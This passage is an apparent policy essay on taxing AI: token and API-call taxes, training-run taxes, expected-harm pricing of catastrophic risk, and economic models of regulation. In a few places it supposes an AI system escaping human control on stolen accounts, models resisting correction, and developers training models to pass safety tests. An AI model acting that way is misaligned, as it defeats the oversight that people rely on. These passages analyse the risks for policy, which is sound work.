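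Casar told DealBook, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that the bill uses two measures to stop companies from gaming the tax by changing what counts as a token. A company would pay 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI, whichever is higher. For most companies the revenue measure would be higher, which would make the "token tax" a 3 per cent tax on sales. For example, a company that sold $1 billion worth of tokens for exactly that price would owe $30 million under the revenue measure, compared with $20 million under the token measure. The token measure is higher only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company earns from AI, which could happen if it gives many of them away to attract users.

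### How much it would raise

The amount raised depends on how much AI the taxed companies sell. If they sell $150 billion a year, a 3 per cent tax would raise $4.5 billion. In RAND's scenario with monopoly prices and no new jobs, labour tax revenue falls by 1.5 per cent of GDP, or $450 billion if American GDP is $30 trillion. The sales and GDP figures are round and unconfirmed. The table compares the revenue with the loss and adds cases in which AI sales are ten times as large. The 10 per cent rate in the last row is a guess at what high unemployment might bring.

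| AI sales in a year | Tax rate | Revenue | Share of the $450 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 3% | $4.5 billion | 1% |
| $1.5 trillion | 3% | $45 billion | 10% |
| $1.5 trillion | 10% | $150 billion | 33% |

If each new job cost $75,000 a year, including health cover and leave, $4.5 billion would pay for 60,000 jobs, while a 10 per cent fall in American employment would put about 16 million people out of work. By comparison, RAND estimates that taxing long-term capital gains the way wages are taxed would raise $100 billion or more a year, without a new tax base.

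Supporters reply that the tax would raise more when people needed it. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) that it would raise little if Silicon Valley's predictions of job losses are wrong and would pay for the response if they are right. This argument is good if AI stays expensive. But a tax on the price of tokens raises little when tokens are cheap, and cheap AI could replace workers even faster. In RAND's scenario with competitive prices and no new jobs, the government would lose labour taxes and have little AI revenue to tax in their place.

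Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help make AI cheap. Under Casar's bill, a company that deploys such a model pays the tax itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A company that fires 200 clerks and installs a model the next week would clearly owe the tax, but a new company that never hired clerks could argue that it had no workforce costs to reduce.

The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, considers it misguided to design policy for mass disruption that has not happened. It points to an unemployment rate of 4.4 per cent and says the evidence that AI explains the slow market for entry-level jobs is weak. Casar's low starting rate partly answers this objection, since most of the tax would take effect only if unemployment rose. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, would start collecting a token tax even before deciding how to spend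 the money. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he argues that millions of displaced people will need support even if AI eventually creates as many jobs as it destroys, because the new jobs may come later and go to other people.

Members of Congress have proposed other AI taxes. A bill by Senator Mark Kelly combines a tax on AI usage with a 5 per cent tax on digital advertising revenue and a 50 per cent tax on excess profits, according to CBS News. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax data centres by the energy they use, so that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". Senator Sanders would collect his tax in company shares.

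### Who pays, and who counts the tokens

Like Gates, executives at the hedge fund Bridgewater have argued for a consumption tax on tokens and robots. OnLabor explains their reasoning by calling the price of a token the "wage paid for machine labor", which would make a tax on tokens the counterpart of the payroll tax on human wages.

*Position* also aims to remove the tax advantage of machines over workers, but its proposed tax would not do so. The tax would be a percentage added to the price of tokens, and only final consumers would pay it. A chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt, because taxing what firms buy from each other distorts production. An insurance company that replaced its claims staff with AI bought from another business would therefore pay no token tax, and it would still save the payroll tax. Bridgewater's plan and Casar's bill would cover this company,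 but they would also distort production.

The exemption makes more sense as a way to share revenue between countries. *Position* proposes taxing companies where the customer is. If a user in Argentina buys tokens from an American company that runs its model in Ireland, Argentina collects the tax. The company could not avoid the tax by moving the data centre, and countries without AI companies of their own would get some of the revenue.

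Someone would have to check the token count for a token tax, but only the company that runs the model sees every token. Many models produce hidden "reasoning" tokens before the visible answer, and a model can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways. A company could charge its customers for more tokens than it reports to the tax office. *Position* proposes that the cloud provider whose computers run the model check the company's figures against its own logs. If that failed, the provider would apply a standard rate based on average use for that type of model, an idea from Norway. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generates its output.

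Only the last resort would work today, because researchers have not yet solved the technical problems of the first two. Companies would also resist it most, since it exposes their trade secrets. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no cloud provider to check it. *Position* suggests an international register of advanced chips to find such companies. A plain tax on revenue avoids most of this work, since accountants already audit revenue.

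The United States could also prevent other countries from taxing tokens. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened tariffs on those that refused to withdraw them. *Position* suggests that a coalition of countries, perhaps led by the EU, might be harder to intimidate than a single one. The size of the EU's market helped it pass its AI Act despite American opposition, but a token tax might face stronger opposition because, unlike the Act, it would give foreign governments a share of American companies' sales.

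### When the government depends on AI revenue

*Position* links lost labour taxes to a gradual loss of human control. Governments look after citizens partly because they need them to work and pay taxes. Some oil states earn most of their income from oil and have less reason to look after their people. The same might be true of a government that lived on AI revenue, so the paper recommends introducing token taxes before governments lose interest in ordinary citizens.

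It is unclear whether the tax would help with this. If it succeeded, the tax itself would make the government depend on AI companies for money, and could make it less willing to slow AI down. For example, if safety officials wanted to halt the release of a new model, a treasury that funded millions of jobs from taxes on AI sales would have a strong reason to object.

Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* applies the trade-off between revenue and deterrence to the leading AI taxes, so one that raises substantial revenue would probably do little to slow AI. Casar hopes to do some of both. But his rate depends on unemployment, so the charge on AI companies would stay at its lowest when everyone had work, even if a laboratory trained a system it could not control that year.

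The bill might not apply to that laboratory anyway. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar describes a tax on the tokens companies sell, while PRIA describes one on the tokens they process. The difference matters for safety because a company that keeps its most capable model for its own research would owe nothing on it if the tax covered only sales, but would have to count and report its internal use if the tax covered processing.

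### A charge on every API call

In 2023 Brian Slesinsky proposed, as a safety measure, a tax on API calls, the requests that programs send to an AI model. Asking a chatbot a question takes one call or a few, but an automated agent may make thousands, because it calls a model to plan a task, again for each step, and again to check the results. The tax would hardly affect a person using a chatbot, but it would make it expensive to experiment with agents that run in loops without supervision.

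Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, objected that the tax could make AI more dangerous because users would try to get more out of each call. Some would send longer requests, but others would replace many calls to a small model with a few calls to a powerful one. Suppose a small model can do a job in 100 calls at 1 cent each, and a large model can do it in one call for $3. The small model is cheaper without a tax, but a tax of 3 cents per call would raise its total to $4, compared with $3.03 for the large model.

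| | Small model, 100 calls | Large model, 1 call |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 5 cents per call | $6.00 | $3.05 |
| 50% of the price | $1.50 | $4.50 |

Without a tax, the small model is cheaper, so the customer uses it. A charge of 5 cents per call makes the large model about half as expensive as the small one, which needs more calls for the same work, and gives developers a reason to build even larger models. A tax of 50 per cent on the price raises revenue but leaves the small model cheaper. For this reason, Mowshowitz would make any tax on use proportional to the computing power consumed.

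He also thought that Slesinsky was taxing the wrong stage. Developers create dangerous capabilities when they train a model, which is expensive. Once the model exists, each call is cheap and usually harmless. A tax on calls therefore discourages millions of people from small, useful tasks, and it affects the decision to train only if it reduces the income developers expect from the finished model. Even then, it does not distinguish between safe and dangerous models.

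Even for risky uses of agents, the tax might have little effect. The cost of calls rarely deters someone who wants to use an agent for something dangerous, so the tax would have to be very high to work. Computing prices also fall quickly, so a tax that doubled the cost of a task would, at most, return users to the prices of a year or two earlier.

### Four problems of enforcement

Mowshowitz's other objections are about collecting the tax. They apply to any tax on AI use that is meant to prevent a loss of control, including a tax on tokens.

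A tax office learns about API calls from the company that sells them, so it may miss a company that uses its own model internally or a student who runs an open-weight model at home. If a model calls itself within a single program, the law may not count that as a call. The government could find such use only by monitoring a huge number of computers, which would be far more intrusive than most AI regulation.

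An AI system that had escaped human control would not pay a tax on tokens, API calls or training runs. It might run on stolen accounts or on computers in several countries, with no company to bill. If it bought computing power from a cloud provider, the provider could add the tax to the price. But the provider would already cut off a customer who did not pay, so the tax would add very little control over the system.

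Timing is a problem even where a taxpayer exists. Companies file returns after the taxed activity has taken place, and tax offices audit them later, often by years. A dangerous system could do its damage in days, so by the time an official noticed that a company had failed to pay, it would be too late for collecting the tax to prevent the damage.

Finally, the tax needs international agreement. A tax high enough to change behaviour would be a large part of the cost of AI, so companies in a tax haven that refused to collect it could sell the same service far more cheaply. China would have little reason to join unless it wanted to slow its own AI development. Opponents of AI regulation often warn that strict rules at home would let China win, and the same warning applies to a tax.

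### Taxing the training run instead

Mowshowitz would tax training runs at a rate that rises faster than their size. An AI governance hackathon run by Apart Research produced a detailed scheme of this general kind, a data tax based on the number of parameters in a model (the numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of training data in bytes. In its simplest form, the tax is the product of these two figures and a rate per byte, minus an allowance that exempts small models.

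The scheme's main example is ChatGPT, with an assumed 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. To charge $1 billion for this model without an allowance, the government would set the rate at about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. A model that detects skin cancer in photographs has 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of data, so its developer would owe 73 cents at the same rate. The charge for ChatGPT would be about 200 times the cost of the training run. The scheme could therefore plausibly stop such a run, whereas most token taxes could not.

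A developer might try to avoid the tax by training the same model in many small steps. To prevent this, the scheme calculates the tax on all the data the model has ever been trained on, then subtracts the tax on the data used in earlier steps. A developer that trains a model on 10 terabytes and later on another 35 pays the same total as if it had used all 45 at once. A company that adapts someone else's model pays only for the data it adds.

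Engineers also multiply parameters by data to estimate roughly how much computing power training needs, so the data tax is close to a compute tax and shares its weaknesses. Developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This can take a lot of computing power with little outside data, so a tax on dataset size might miss training that a compute tax would cover.

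The simple version of the data tax is a roughly constant multiple of the cost of computing. A steeper tax charges larger training runs at a higher rate. For example, if the tax equals the square of the run's cost in billions of dollars, a run that costs ten times as much is taxed a hundred times as much.

| Cost of the training run | Tax | Tax as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | 1% |
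| $100 million | $10 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | 1,000% |

This reverses the incentive of the charge per call. A developer that can do a job with several small models saves money by not training a large one. But it can also save by reporting one large run as several small ones. Reporting the $1 billion run as ten smaller runs would reduce the tax to $100 million. To prevent this, the law would have to add up successive runs on the same model, as the data tax does, and define when separately trained parts form a single system.

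The size of a training run is an imperfect measure of a model's danger. As the Tax Policy Center notes, when training becomes more efficient, developers can build an equally capable model with less computing power, so the tax on it falls. This reduces government revenue, but the effect on safety is worse because capable models become cheaper to train and are taxed less at the same time. A government would have to keep raising the rate to maintain the tax's effect.

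*Position* argues that tokens are a better tax base than computing operations because a tax on operations shrinks as models become more efficient. If a company halves the operations needed to write 1,000 tokens of code, the tax on operations falls by half, even though the tokens replace as much human work as before. The argument would hold for a fixed charge per token, but the paper proposes a percentage of the price. If competition leads the company to pass the savings on to customers, the token tax will fall too.

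Taxing training like pollution is also difficult because similar training runs may add different amounts of risk. A thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much damage as one, so a single price per litre of fuel suits them all. But the first company to train a more capable model may add a great deal of risk, while the tenth to train a similar one adds much less. A tax based on absolute size would charge both the same. A government could instead base the charge on how far a model exceeds the best existing one, but so few companies train models at that level that it might be simpler to make each of them ask for permission.

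### Does taxing training solve the four problems?

Taxing training deals with internal use better than taxing calls does. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, whether the developer plans to sell the model or keep it. According to *Position*, cloud providers already record how much computing power their customers use and whether it goes into training or running models. Governments have also used training compute as a threshold in regulation, as in the EU's AI Act. However, a developer that owns its data centres would still have to report its own training runs. Once it has paid, the tax does not limit how it uses the model inside the company or how much access it gives the model.

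The developer pays a tax on training runs before the system exists, so the tax office doesn't have to collect it from a system that has escaped. The tax helps only by discouraging some developers from making systems that might escape. It does nothing about a system that escapes after its developer has paid. If that system trained a successor on stolen computing power, the tax office would again be unable to collect.

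A tax on training avoids the timing problem only if the developer has to pay before the run starts. An ordinary annual tax would be due after the model was finished, perhaps after its release. A developer that has to declare the size of a run in advance, pay the charge and wait for a receipt is close to needing a licence. The government could then use the same procedure to refuse a run, which would protect people more than any charge the developer was willing to pay.

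International agreement remains the hardest problem. Large training runs are easier to find than ordinary use, because they need big data centres, a lot of electricity and chips that few companies make. As a fallback, Mowshowitz also suggests that officials can ask whether anyone paid tax on a model once it is on the market. A country with many customers could keep out models whose developers had not paid, which would give foreign companies a reason to pay. This exclusion would not affect a foreign government that trained a model for its own use, or a company willing to give up that market.

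Mowshowitz also mentions a tax on chips. Since few companies make the most advanced ones, a government could collect it at the factory or at the point of sale. But the tax would be the same whether the chips were later used to forecast the weather or to train a dangerous model.

### A 10 per cent tax and a very large prize

Even if every developer pays the tax, it still has to change what they do. In an example with invented figures, a company expects to earn $200 billion if it is the first to build a much more capable AI system. More computing power improves its chances, but each additional $5 billion of computing power helps less than the one before.

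| Spending on compute | Chance of being first | Expected winnings | Gain from the last $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 20% | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| $10 billion | 28% | $56 billion | $16 billion |
| $15 billion | 33% | $66 billion | $10 billion |
| $20 billion | 34% | $68 billion | $2 billion |

Without a tax, the company spends $15 billion on three steps of computing power. The third step costs $5 billion and brings in $10 billion, while a fourth would cost the same and bring in only $2 billion. A 10 per cent tax raises the price of each step to $5.5 billion, but the company still buys three and trains the same model, paying $1.5 billion in tax. The company would give up the third step only if the tax exceeded 100 per cent, the second only above 220 per cent, and the whole project only above 700 per cent.

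A company with a fixed budget would respond more. If it had $15 billion to spend, including tax, it could buy about $13.6 billion of computing power, or 9 per cent less. But if the computing power used for the largest models quadruples every year, a 9 per cent cut would delay the company by only about 25 days. Its competitors would lose as much time if they paid the same tax, so its chance of being first would hardly change.

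A flat tax would discourage the wrong projects. Suppose a hospital supplier can train a model to read X-rays for $1 million and expects to earn $1.05 million from it. A $100,000 tax would turn its profit into a loss, so it would drop the project, while the company that hopes to win $200 billion would carry on. A steep tax with an allowance for small runs would avoid this. But to affect the largest developers, its top rate would have to be several times the cost of the run, far above any rate in Congress's token taxes. A rate based on the harm of a catastrophe would also be difficult to estimate.

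### A small tax as a source of records

A tax too small to deter anyone might still give the government useful information. To collect it, officials need to know who is training a model, where, on which chips and with how much computing power. The hackathon scheme would require developers to keep a record of each project, and data centres to store logs of which model their chips worked on and how much data they processed. Anyone who disabled the logging would be guilty of serious tax evasion. A government with these records could see which companies were about to train an unusually large model and where to send inspectors.

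The reports developers would have to file are a better argument for a low tax on training than the hope that it will slow anyone down. They would be most useful if developers filed them before the run and the people responsible for AI safety could read them. American tax law keeps returns confidential, so Congress would have to allow the tax authorities to share them. Officials would also need more information than a tax return normally contains, because the size of a run shows how much a developer spent but little about whether the model will accept correction or what the company plans to connect it to.

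A government could also demand the records without a tax. Developers would have less reason to hide a training run if they owed no tax on it, and the government could require them to report on safety tests and security as well as the run's size. But a tax can pay for the inspectors, and it gives the government a financial reason to look for undeclared runs.

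## How large a tax would match the risk of catastrophe

A corrective tax on a training run should equal the run's expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Governments put a money value on deaths when they decide whether a safer road or cleaner air is worth the cost. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied the same method to the risk that AI kills everyone, and a government could use his figures to set the tax.

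### What a 1 per cent risk of death is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the American GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

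According to Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school, Jones is considering the danger that someone might use AI to engineer a virus that kills everyone, or that a superintelligent AI might wipe people out, perhaps without malice. His figure of 1 per cent is cautious, because the median estimate of the risk in the survey of AI researchers he cites was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

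The sum counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter on catastrophe policy, argue that a democratic government should count this way. Voters would not accept the extreme sacrifices that counting all future generations would justify, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do now.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Willingness to pay is only an upper limit, because money spent on safety may achieve little. Jones therefore built a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not, and spending on safety makes the bad outcome less likely. The person should keep spending until the next dollar is worth as much in consumption as in added safety. This gives a simple formula:

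safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent, and Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum. The risk is 1 per cent. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 gives 1.8 per cent.

For the full model, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, the best amount is 8.3 per cent of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero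 in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life they are based on. Under the main assumptions, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but measures spending in ten-year periods. If both used the same units, the main assumptions would justify no spending.

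The case for spending therefore depends on finding safety measures that work much better than Jones assumes. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. To justify that cost, it would need to cut the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. That seems possible, but nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Neither the figure of $100,000 per person nor a tax based on it depends on this part of the model.

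### Whether to build the system at all

Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks what to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether people should want it. They compare a future in which AI makes everyone extremely rich with several in which a misaligned system takes over and humanity dies out. Like Jones, they find that even a small probability of extinction justifies large investments in safety. They also find that it would often be better not to develop the technology if nobody can eliminate the risk.

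This result depends on how much good unlimited wealth could do. If it could make life at most 25 per cent better, nobody should accept more than a 20 per cent risk of death to get it, because an 80 per cent chance of a life worth 125 is worth the same as a certain life worth 100. If there is no such ceiling, a large enough fortune can outweigh any risk short of certain death. Growiec and Prettner find that only this assumption makes building AI preferable to not building it, and that even then people would pay a lot for safety. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lets people live longer.

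If not building is the better choice, a corrective tax set at the right level would be so high that no developer paid it.

### The tax on a single training run

Suppose a training run adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. If we count only the roughly 340 million Americans and value each life at $10 million, the expected harm is $340 billion. If the added chance is 1 in a million, the expected harm is $3.4 billion. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the risk of any real run. The last column of the table applies them to the company from the earlier example of a $200 billion prize. That company expected to win $66 billion by using $15 billion of computing power, for an expected profit of $51 billion.

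| Added chance of killing everyone | Tax on the run | Effect on a company that hopes to clear $51 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion | Cancels the run |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | Cancels the run |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | Trains the model, loses two-thirds of the gain |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.4 billion | Trains the model, loses 7 per cent of the gain |
| 1 in 1 billion | $3.4 million | Hardly notices |

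The company cancels the run if officials put the added chance of catastrophe above about 1 in 67,000. So the same tax law can be a ban or a minor business cost, depending only on officials' guess about that probability.

Expert opinion does little to narrow the range. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, from 0 per cent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to almost 100 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures of about 10 to 25 per cent. These estimates are for AI as a whole, but if a hundred large runs shared a 10 per cent risk equally, each would add a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the tax on each would be $3.4 trillion, compared with zero on LeCun's estimate.

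The calculation also leaves out most of the people at risk. If it counted all 8 billion or so people at the same value per life, the charge for a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would be $8 trillion. But a model might help researchers cure diseases and bring benefits for which its developer is never paid. A government that charges for harm to others should, in fairness, subtract these benefits from the charge.

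Unlike a tax on the size of the training run, a tax on estimated risk would give developers a strong reason to invest in safety, just as a tax on smoke gives a factory a reason to fit a filter. A developer that halved the added chance of catastrophe from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million would save $1.7 billion. But officials would have to tell these two probabilities apart. If they relied on safety tests, developers could save the same $1.7 billion by training models to pass, without making the models safer.

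### When developers think their models are safe

A government could avoid estimating the probability by charging for the harm only after it occurs. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and even with smaller harms, the developer would rely on its own estimate of the risk when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a model will do $100 billion of damage if it goes wrong. Officials think the chance is 10 per cent, while the developer sincerely believes it is 1 per cent. The officials expect the developer to owe $10 billion on average, but the developer expects to owe $1 billion. If the developer can earn $5 billion from the model, it will release it.

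*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses this kind of disagreement. A tax charged in advance at the officials' estimate would stop the release in the example, but it would not fully correct the developer's decisions. An optimistic developer expects a trial of its model to end well, so it values the trial too highly and runs it on too many people. To correct this, officials would have to know what the developer believes, but developers would claim to be more pessimistic than they are to lower their tax.

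Guerreiro and colleagues recommend testing and approval in place of the tax. The regulator either allows a release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the model. They cite Anthropic's restricted launch of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a limited release. In their analysis, this procedure gives the best possible result without anyone having to know the developer's beliefs. But they assume that the regulator can reverse the first release, which it could not do if a system escaped control during the trial.

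### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

A tax fixes the price of computing power and lets the company decide how much to use. A quantity limit fixes how much it may use, whatever that is worth to it. If officials knew everything, they could get the same result either way. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when companies know their own costs and the government does not:

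advantage of the tax = (σ² ÷ 2c²) × (c − b)

Here b is how fast the harm from an extra unit rises as the company uses more, and c is how fast the company's cost of giving up a unit rises as it uses less. The variance σ² measures how wrong the government may be about the company's costs. The tax is better if the result is positive, and the limit is better if it is negative.

Suppose each unit of computing power is worth $1 billion less to a company than the one before, so c is 1. The government does not know whether the company's prospects are good or poor. With a tax of $4 billion per unit, the company would use 8 units if its prospects were good and 4 if poor. With a limit of 6 units, it would use 6 in either case. The table shows the effect, in billions of dollars, of choosing the tax over the limit. The "steep" column assumes that an extra unit does $4 billion of harm when the company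 uses 6 units, and that this amount rises by $3 billion with each further unit.

| Company's prospects | Units used | Value to the company before tax | Harm, if always $4 billion per unit | Harm, if steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8, not 6 | +10 | +8 | +14 |
| Poor | 4, not 6 | −6 | −8 | −2 |

If every unit does the same harm, the tax is better by $2 billion whatever the company's prospects, because the company expands when computing power is worth more than the harm and cuts back when it is worth less. If harm rises steeply, the tax is worse by $4 billion in both cases. With good prospects, the company uses two extra units that are worth $10 billion to it but do $14 billion of harm. With poor prospects, it gives up two units worth $6 billion that would have done only $2 billion of harm. The government's estimate of what a unit is worth is off by $2 billion in either direction, so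 σ² is 4. Weitzman's formula then gives the same answers, 2 when b is 0 and −4 when b is 3.

A tax therefore suits harm that builds up gradually, like factory smoke or a data centre's electricity use, where a small error in the size of the tax does little damage. A limit is better suited to a danger that rises sharply at a certain point. If only models above some level of capability could resist correction, a tax set slightly too low would let a company build such a model.

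The comparison is less clear if nobody knows exactly where the line is. If officials think it lies between 6 and 7 units, the expected harm still rises steeply there, so a limit of 6 is better. But if it could be anywhere from 1 to 100 units, each extra unit adds about the same small chance of crossing it. The expected harm per extra unit is then almost flat, and a tax is better under Weitzman's rule. The case for a limit on training therefore depends on knowing at least roughly where the danger begins.

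The basic formula leaves out another reason to prefer a limit to a tax for AI, because it assumes that a company's costs are unrelated to the harm it does. A developer will pay the most for computing power when it expects an unusually capable model, which is probably also unusually dangerous. The developer would then pay the tax and proceed, so the tax would fail in the cases where restraint was most important.

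A tax whose rate rose as steeply as the harm would do better than a flat tax or a fixed limit. In the steep case, this tax would lead the company to use 6.5 units if its prospects were good and 5.5 if they were poor. The steep tax on training runs that Mowshowitz suggested could work this way, but only if officials knew how the harm grew with use as well as its approximate size.

*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extended the comparison to several governments whose pollution affects one another. Each should choose between a tax and a limit by the same rule, based on its own benefits and costs. But a government that considers only its own people will still set the tax too low or the limit too high. International limits on AI development, which a later section covers, are meant to solve this problem.

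### Learning about the danger over time

Estimates of the risk should change as evidence comes in. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that may prove disastrous. In their model, every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot go back, and the damage is larger the more capable the new technology has become.

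In the main example, people initially believe there is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the belief falls to about 13 per cent after ten years without a disaster, 8 per cent after twenty and 3 per cent after forty. If disaster struck, half of the sectors that had switched to the technology would be unable to go back, and the damage in each would be between one and five times its output.

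Delaying adoption means giving up extra output, but it avoids locking sectors into the new technology before people know more. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Adoption is slow at first and accelerates later. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

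If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Faster progress makes the possible damage grow faster too, and it puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a few years of delay would sacrifice relatively little. This applies only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. If the damage would be smaller, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

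Companies adopt too early because they count only the part of the damage that they would bear themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman derive the yearly tax that would correct this in each sector:

tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q ÷ (ρ − g)

μ is the belief that a disaster will come, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. δ is the damage to society and γ is the part the company bears, both as multiples of the technology's productivity Q. Dividing by the interest rate ρ minus the technology's growth rate g turns a yearly loss into the total value of all future losses.

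If a disaster would do damage worth three times a sector's output and companies would bear a third of that damage, the tax starts at about 71 per cent of the sector's output, given the example's values and growth of 2.6 per cent. It falls to about 12 per cent after forty years without a disaster. This risk is much less extreme than human extinction, but the tax is still far higher than any Congress is considering.

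A uniform tax across sectors generally falls short because it delays adoption of AI in every sector but cannot change the order in which they adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that produces disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1 for a platform and 5 for society, while in factory design it would cause a loss of 2 for the company and 2 for society. The factory should adopt AI first, but the platform adopts it first under any uniform tax because it has less to lose. A uniform tax gives the right order only if the sectors where AI is most dangerous to society are also those where it is most dangerous to the companies using it.

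If the government cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it can bar the most dangerous uses until a certain date and allow the others. This changes the order in which uses are adopted, and combining it with a uniform tax works better than either policy alone. Officials still need to know roughly which uses are most dangerous, but that is easier to judge than the exact harm in every sector.

For the risk of losing control of AI, the weakest assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however much they use the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues describe work by the economist Joshua Gans in which people learn by using it, which can justify faster adoption if they can reverse their decision. But AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Ten years without incident from systems too weak to resist correction would be little evidence of how a system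 strong enough to resist it would behave, so the tax should not fall just because time has passed.

### Which harms suit a tax

Faivre and Cen asked what a government would need to measure to tax each of the main harms of AI. The table gives the main difficulty they see in each case.

| Harm | Difficulty for a tax |
|---|---|
| Electricity and water use | Separating AI from other computing |
| Job losses | Telling workers whom AI replaces from those it makes more productive |
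| Misinformation | Tracing the damage to a particular output or platform |
| Discrimination and loss of privacy | A price may imply that some amount of violation is acceptable |
| Cyberattacks | Predicting which abilities attackers will exploit |
| Catastrophic risk | Estimating the model's capability, the probability and the harm |

They find the strongest case for narrow taxes on specific harms, and resource use comes closest to this. Catastrophic risk is furthest from it because all three quantities are speculative. A government can check its estimate of water use against a meter and revise a carbon tax as the climate changes, but it can't use repeated observations to calculate the probability of human extinction.

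Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on profits above a normal level to address the risks of very large models. This would take money from the companies that gain most but, like any tax on profits, would not favour the careful ones. A developer that spent all its revenue on larger models might have no profit to tax in the years when it took the greatest risks. They also consider lower rates for companies whose models do well on safety benchmarks, though they warn that firms might learn to do well on the benchmarks and change little else.

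### A rough price or none

Supporters of a tax can reply that developers now pay nothing for the risk of catastrophe, which almost nobody believes is correct. Faivre and Cen themselves accept that a rough, uniform rate can be the best choice when officials cannot find the exact one. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose developers are planning many equally dangerous training runs, with expected profits spread evenly from very small to very large. The loss to society then grows with the square of the error in the tax, so any tax below twice the true harm is better than none.

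However, a tax set cautiously low might achieve very little. Suppose officials charge $3.4 billion because they assume a risk of 1 in a million, and the true risk is 1 in 10,000. The tax covers 1 per cent of the harm and removes only about 2 per cent of the loss. Charging $340 billion when the true risk is 1 in a million would be much worse than charging nothing, because it would stop nearly every worthwhile run. A rough tax is useful when estimates of the risk differ by a factor of two, but here they differ by factors of a hundred or more.

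The revenue is a better reason for a low tax. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates AI models. A charge of $3.4 billion on a single training run would cover that 340 times over if Congress reserved the money for it. If a small part of the revenue paid for research that noticeably lowered the risk, that research would do more good than the higher cost of training.

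A tax may also be easier to pass than a limit. Faivre and Cen point out that a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while opponents can block most other bills that lack a larger one. They also warn that companies may treat payment as moral permission to carry on. A law that charged $3.4 billion for a run would therefore have to state that paying the tax did not authorise the run.

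## Liability and compulsory insurance

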